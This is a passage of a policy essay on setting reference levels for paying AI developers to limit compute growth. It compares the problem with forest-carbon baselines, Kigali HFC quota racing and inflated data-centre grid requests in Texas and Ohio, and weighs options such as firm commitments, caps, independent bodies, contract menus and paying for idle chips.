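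A single company's compute spending may grow at a different rate from the industry's. You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares that rate with threefold annual growth at OpenAI. If those rates held for three years, Anthropic would spend 64 times as much on compute as it does today, and OpenAI 27 times as much. A payer who used one industry rate for both would be too generous to one company or too strict with the other.

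The capability index, measured in points, is less sensitive to the assumed growth rate because its trend is a straight line. Over three years, it would rise 42 points at 14 points a year, or 18 points at 6 a year. An earlier fit by Epoch AI put the change of pace in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. Those rates would add about 24 or 45 points over three years.

The pace of progress also changed at different times for different companies. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that the change in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores began rising faster only in late 2025, when their yearly gain roughly doubled. A reference level for Anthropic based on data up to mid-2025 would have projected about half the progress that followed. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was late in using large-scale reinforcement learning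 to train reasoning models. If AI's help with research caused the change instead, the pace could keep increasing, and a straight line fitted to any past period would soon be too low.

### Why an average of past years would not work

Most forest countries use a historical average as their reference level, which is reasonable where clearing fluctuates around a fairly steady rate. Computing power for AI has grown so fast that its past average is a very poor predictor of the next year's level.

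Suppose chip purchases have grown 2.5-fold a year and reached 1 unit in the latest year. Purchases in the four years before were 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and 0.026 units, so a reference level set at the five-year average would be 0.33 units. If growth continues at the same rate, purchases will average 32 units a year over the next five years, about 98 times the reference level.

A developer that stopped growing would still buy 1 unit a year, three times its level. It would be paid nothing unless it cut its purchases to less than a third of the latest year's. The ten-year reference period that Gamarra and colleagues recommend for forests would make this worse, because the average would fall to 0.17 units.

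A historical average of a developer's best scores on a capability index would also fail as a reference level. The developer's best score to date cannot fall, so it would never drop below that average, even if the developer closed its research department.

The payer could extend the past trend by averaging past growth instead of past amounts. But then each year in the reference period has a large effect on the level. With yearly growth factors of 6, 2.5 and 2.5 for 2023 to 2025, the level three years later would be 37.5 times today's amount. Leaving out 2023 would lower it to 15.6 times.

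## How could an AI reference level avoid rewarding exaggerated ambitions?

Because past growth rates give such different levels, a payer could instead ask AI developers what they plan to build and measure restraint against that. Electricity companies have recently had to rely on similar plans to estimate how much power data centres will need, and most of those plans proved a poor guide.

### Data centres on paper

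Companies that want to connect a large new site to the Texas grid apply to its operator, ERCOT. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a company only had to fill out an information form to join the queue. By April 2026, the queue held requests for 445.8 gigawatts (GW) by 2033, according to ERCOT (2026). Data centres account for most of that total, which is about five times the highest demand Texas has ever recorded.

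| Stage, April 2026 | GW | Share of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to draw power, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Drawing power | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Many of these sites are not due to open for years, so the last row doesn't show that the rest are fictitious. Projects whose opening date has passed are a fairer test. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025), a presentation by an ERCOT planning manager, found that data centres due to open in 2022–2024 were drawing 49.8% of the power their developers had requested.

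Duplicate requests explain part of the excess. The energy economist Severin Borenstein said that developers routinely file requests for the same project with several utilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). This makes sense for a developer that needs one site and doesn't know which utility can connect it first, but a total of the requests will count the same data centre several times.

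Announcements are similarly unreliable. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* cites a database in which 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025 were still at the pre-execution stage. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to 11 GW of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. By comparison, nearly 6 GW came online in 2025.

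Sightline's figures later led to headlines that half of the US data centres due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) disagreed in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts and tracks construction by satellite. Over six months, the firm's forecast of how much capacity the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1%. Most of the speculative plans came from newcomers. One had announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 megawatts (MW) due in 2026, but satellite images showed no progress and its website had little more than a contact button.

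Frontier developers mostly use large builders, so outsiders can probably predict their capacity for the coming year quite well. Their longer-term ambitions are less certain. MEED reports that Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and its partners, halted planned sites in the UK and Norway and decided not to expand its main site in Texas. A payer who had included those sites in a reference level would have paid for cancellations that happened anyway.

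The payer also can't tell from a developer's buildings what it will do with its chips. Only the developer knows how good its unreleased models are, which experiments have failed and how much computing power it plans to move from serving customers to research. A developer that has quietly given up on a line of research could still list it in the plan it shows the payer.

### The Kigali baseline years

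Companies may also spend money to raise a baseline. The closest industrial precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. The amendment limits production and doesn't pay for reductions, but the limit makes refrigerant scarce, so a producer's share of the permitted output is valuable.

Developed countries' baselines rest on their average production in 2011–2013, which ended before governments reached the agreement, according to the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). For China and many other developing countries, governments chose 2020–2022, presumably because they expected these countries to be using far more HFCs by then, in place of older refrigerants called HCFCs. The choice also gave producers more than three years' notice of the baseline years.

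Some Chinese producers sped up construction so that their plants would be ready before the baseline years and they could compete for larger quotas, according to China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020). In 2019, yearly capacity for the three main HFCs grew by 170,000 tonnes. By September 2022 it had reached about 1.18 million tonnes, more than twice what the industry had produced in 2021, according to figures in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times. China banned new capacity for five HFCs from 2022, the last baseline year, but IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs* notes that the ban exempted projects if officials had already approved their environmental assessments.

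Producers then cut their prices to sell more. In 2020 Juhua, one of the largest, sold 46% more HFCs than the year before at prices 32% lower, and its profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million. When Securities Times interviewed the companies in early 2023, the refrigerant R32 sold for 12,000–14,000 yuan a tonne and cost about 18,000 to make. A representative of Yonghe said it had stopped making R32 a month or two earlier because its past sales should already earn it enough quota. Someone at Sanmei said that sales in 2023 no longer affected quotas, so there was no reason to sell at a loss.

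This could be worthwhile for a producer. Selling one extra tonne in each of the three years, at a loss of 4,000–6,000 yuan per tonne, costs 12,000–18,000 yuan in total. If quotas follow average sales, the producer is then allowed to sell one more tonne every year. China's limit stays at the baseline from 2024 to 2028, so, ignoring interest, the producer recovers its losses in those five years if each extra tonne of quota earns a profit of 2,400–3,600 yuan.

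There is good evidence that companies expanded and sold at a loss to win quota. Several of them said so, and stopping production after the baseline years fits their account. But excess capacity and weak demand during the pandemic also lowered profits, and the companies had a reason to tell investors that low profits were part of a strategy. The financial analysts Tang, Zhang and Xing (2024), in *制冷剂*, also attribute the growth in capacity between 2018 and 2022 to competition for quotas.

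It is much less clear how far this raised China's national baseline. Juhua may have taken many of its extra sales from rivals, which would change who got the quota but not the total. Hu (2024), in *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation*, puts China's production at the equivalent of 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2019 and its production baseline at 1.852 billion. The difference between these figures doesn't measure inflation because, according to the draft quota plan *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案*, the baseline also includes an allowance for the older refrigerants equal to 65% of their own baseline.

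Cooling Post reports that China's HFC consumption in 2023 was only 85% of its baseline, and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* warns that the limit leaves room for emissions to grow. Because of the same allowance, some of that room would exist even if no company had sought a larger quota.

An AI developer could raise its baseline more cheaply than the refrigerant makers did, because it can keep using any extra chips it buys in the reference years. The refrigerant makers lost money on every extra tonne and had nothing left of it afterwards.

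### Past data, firm commitments and caps

Nobody has yet set a reference level for an AI developer. The claims about AI below are therefore inferred from forests, refrigerants and power grids, and the dollar amounts are invented.

A payer could use only data from before anyone proposed the scheme, which would stop developers from buying chips to raise their level. The United States came close to this with HFCs. Under a law passed in 2020, it based companies' allowances on their three highest years between 2011 and 2019, according to EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*. No company could change its figures for those years after the law passed, although some may have guessed after the 2016 agreement that limits were coming.

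However, old data go out of date quickly. If chip purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, purchases three years ago were about a fifteenth of today's, so the payer would have to choose a growth rate to project the old figures forward. The cut-off date may also need to be earlier than the first formal proposal, because AI companies were already discussing common limits in public in November 2026. As with forests, the method works only for the first baseline.

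Another rule would count future plans only if developers had committed money to them. The utility AEP Ohio applied a similar rule to data centres' requests for power. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs of data centers?* (Tomich, 2026) reports that in 2025 the utility had requests from 50 data-centre customers for 30 GW. When it asked for a fee and a formal study request, 13.0 GW remained, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. When it asked for 12-year contracts with large financial commitments, developers signed for 5.6 GW. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says AEP itself inflated the 30 GW figure, according to The Highland County Press' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff working, critics aren't buying it*. If so, the contracts deterred fewer projects than AEP suggests, but they still produced a much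 better forecast.

Texas has tried two ways to correct its forecast of electricity demand. In 2025 ERCOT, the grid operator, counted signed contracts in full but scaled down requests backed only by an officer's letter, so that a data centre asking for 100 MW counted as 27.6 MW. In 2026 the utilities' data produced a forecast of 368 GW for 2032, which few people in the industry found credible (ERCOT, *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast*, 2026). The state regulator decided to rely on mature, fully studied projects instead of scaling everything down by past completion rates.

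The regulator's choice would suit a payer too. Scaling down requests can give a reasonable total for planning power lines, but a developer that wants credit for 100 MW could respond by asking for 362 MW. A uniform discount also offers too little to developers with serious projects and free money to those without, as with Congo's planned plantations.

But paperwork alone is a weak filter. In June, ERCOT expected roughly 100 GW or somewhat more to qualify for its first group study, which was meant for projects with land and financing. Vegas (2026) told state legislators in *ERCOT Update* that about 205 GW appeared eligible by late July. ERCOT may have underestimated how many projects were ready, or developers may have hurried to assemble the documents. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT now plans to audit the provisionally qualified projects, with a report due on 10 December 2026.

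Physical evidence is harder to produce than a promise. In March 2025 the developer of a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 MW by the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that satellite images from mid-December showed enough cooling equipment for only about 25 MW. But construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so chips and buildings can support a forecast for the next year or two and are of little use for later years.

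Money at risk also becomes weaker evidence once developers expect to be paid for cancelling. Suppose a company can leave a power contract by paying $50 million. A company with a real project would want at least that fee plus its lost profit to abandon it, say $80 million. If the payer offers $80 million, another company can sign a contract it never meant to use, cancel it and keep $30 million. Any payment large enough to stop the real project also covers the fee for cancelling the sham contract. The payer could avoid this by counting only commitments made before anyone expected payment, but then it would miss real projects that developers have planned since.

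A cap on upward adjustments would limit how much the payer can lose, though developers would probably treat it as a target, as forest countries often did. The cap would have to apply to the level itself rather than the growth rate, because even a small increase in the growth rate compounds. Raising a yearly growth factor from 2.5 to 2.75 raises the level by 33% after three years and 61% after five. Under any cap, a developer whose progress is genuinely speeding up would find its level too strict and stay out, and that may be the developer the payer most wants to slow down.

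### An independent body, a menu or payment for idle chips

A payer could also have an independent body set the level. The developer would neither choose nor pay this body, which would avoid some of the problems of forest projects, where certification bodies earn more when they approve more credits. The body would need the power to decide the number, which the UN's forest reviewers lack. It could also estimate chip purchases for the whole industry and divide that estimate among developers. One company could then get a higher level only if others got lower ones, so its rivals would have a reason to point out exaggerated claims.

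Such a body would still depend on developers for information about research and unreleased models, and outsiders might see little of that information, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the total were divided according to recent purchases, developers would also compete for shares, as the refrigerant makers did.

The payer could avoid relying on the developer's plans by offering a menu of contracts, adapted from the two-part contracts for landowners. One option could combine a strict reference level with a high price for each chip not bought, and another could combine a more generous level with a lower price. With the right terms, no developer would gain by pretending to have larger plans.

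To find those terms, the payer needs a fair idea of the range of likely paths and the probability of each. That range is far wider for AI chips than in the forest example, since levels based on two recent growth rates differ fourteenfold. With so wide a range, the payer would have to give away a large information rent or let the contracts lose much of their effect. There are also too few frontier developers to estimate the probabilities from past behaviour, and a developer may not know its own path if that depends on research it hasn't finished.

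The last option is to pay for something inspectors can observe, such as chips that a developer leaves idle. Nobody would need to estimate what the developer would have done otherwise, so the developer could gain nothing by exaggerating its plans. Inspectors could list the chips by serial number and check that they were disconnected. Shutting down a whole data centre would be easier to verify, because its electricity use would fall sharply. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT is building a system to order some large sites to cut their electricity use during grid emergencies, and it plans to feed live readings from those sites into the system.

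Companies could buy chips just to be paid for leaving them idle. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 a year ($40,000 spread over a four-year life) and earns its owner $12,000 a year after electricity. The payer has to offer more than $12,000 a year to get the owner to switch it off. If it offers $12,500, anyone can buy another chip, leave it in its box and make $2,500 a year. As long as it is profitable to buy chips and use them, a payment high enough to idle existing chips will also make it profitable to buy more and leave them idle.

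The payer could accept only chips that a developer owned before a certain date. But the developer could offer its oldest chips, which it might have retired anyway, and spend the money on new ones. To prevent that, the payer would need to limit the total computing power the developer keeps in use. The contract would then be a paid version of the limits that Westover and Sheffield propose. It still wouldn't require a forecast, but the payer would pay developers that would have stayed under the limit anyway, just as a payment for all standing forest goes mostly to owners who would never have cleared it.

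### Where the comparison with forests breaks down

The forest programmes offer little help with how AI developers respond to each other. A developer's plans depend directly on what a few rivals do, while the amount of forest a country clears depends mainly on domestic conditions and world prices, although payments can shift some clearing elsewhere.

Suppose company B would buy 100 units of computing power if its rival A kept racing, but only 60 if A slowed down. If the payer sets B's reference level at 100 and technical trouble then slows A down, B buys 60 units and is paid for a reduction of 40 it would have made anyway. If the payer sets the level at 60 and A keeps racing, B has to cut its purchases by 40 units before earning anything, and would probably refuse. The payer could tie B's level to what A actually buys, much as Congo's programme ties its logging level to the actual harvest.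 But the payer would have to estimate how strongly B reacts to A, and B would be paid more whenever A sped up.

Errors are also less likely to cancel out with so few developers. If errors were independent and of the same size, four AI developers would have twice the combined uncertainty of sixteen forest programmes. In practice, the AI developers' errors would be linked, because the developers buy from the same chip makers and copy each other's methods.

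Forest savings also add up, because no single clearing can undo the work of a hundred programmes, but restraint in AI may not. A payer could get nine developers to halve their computing power, only for the tenth to find a method that makes the cuts irrelevant. One of the nine might find it too, and still be paid for using fewer chips. Paying for each unit of restraint makes sense only if small reductions add up to safety, and the danger may come mostly from one large advance. Because AI computing power grows exponentially, an error in the projected growth rate also soon outweighs any reduction a developer is likely to offer.

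Secrecy may be the most serious difference. Researchers could check forest projects years later because satellites had photographed the land for decades. Satellite images of data centres show walls and cooling equipment, but not what the chips are calculating. If nobody records how a developer divided its computing power in 2026, researchers will need the developer's own files to reconstruct it later. An inflated level for AI could therefore go undetected much longer than one for forests.

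### Would payments make developers race first?

The most serious objection to paying for restraint is that it rewards the developers who showed the least. A developer that expanded as fast as it could would have a higher reference level than a cautious one, and so more restraint to sell. Developers who expected such payments would therefore have a reason to expand first, as the Chinese refrigerant makers did to win quota. A payer that fears advanced AI would also find it hard to refuse a developer that has raced ahead and then asks for money to stop, which is the commitment problem in Calel's model.

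AI developers already race for customers and investors, and a payment that may never come would add little to those motives. The refrigerant makers, by contrast, knew in advance which years would count. This is only partly reassuring, and becomes less so as a scheme gets closer and developers can estimate what it would pay.

It is better to make the payment independent of how much a developer has built. Each developer could receive the same sum for staying below a common limit, so a company that doubled its computing power beforehand would be paid no more. The international half of Guyana's formula with Norway had a similar advantage.

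Equal payments large enough to persuade the leading developer would be a windfall for the others, and new companies might claim to be frontier developers to collect them. To exclude such companies, the payer would need to base eligibility on what companies had done before a past date. This would reward racing before that date but not after it.

Replacing payments with unpaid limits would not necessarily solve the problem either. The Kigali Amendment imposed limits, and producers raced to sell more because they expected their quotas to follow their past sales. If governments set each AI developer's allowance in proportion to the computing power it already used, developers would have a similar reason to buy chips early. The same limit for every company would remove that reason, although whoever reached it first would still have profited from doing so.
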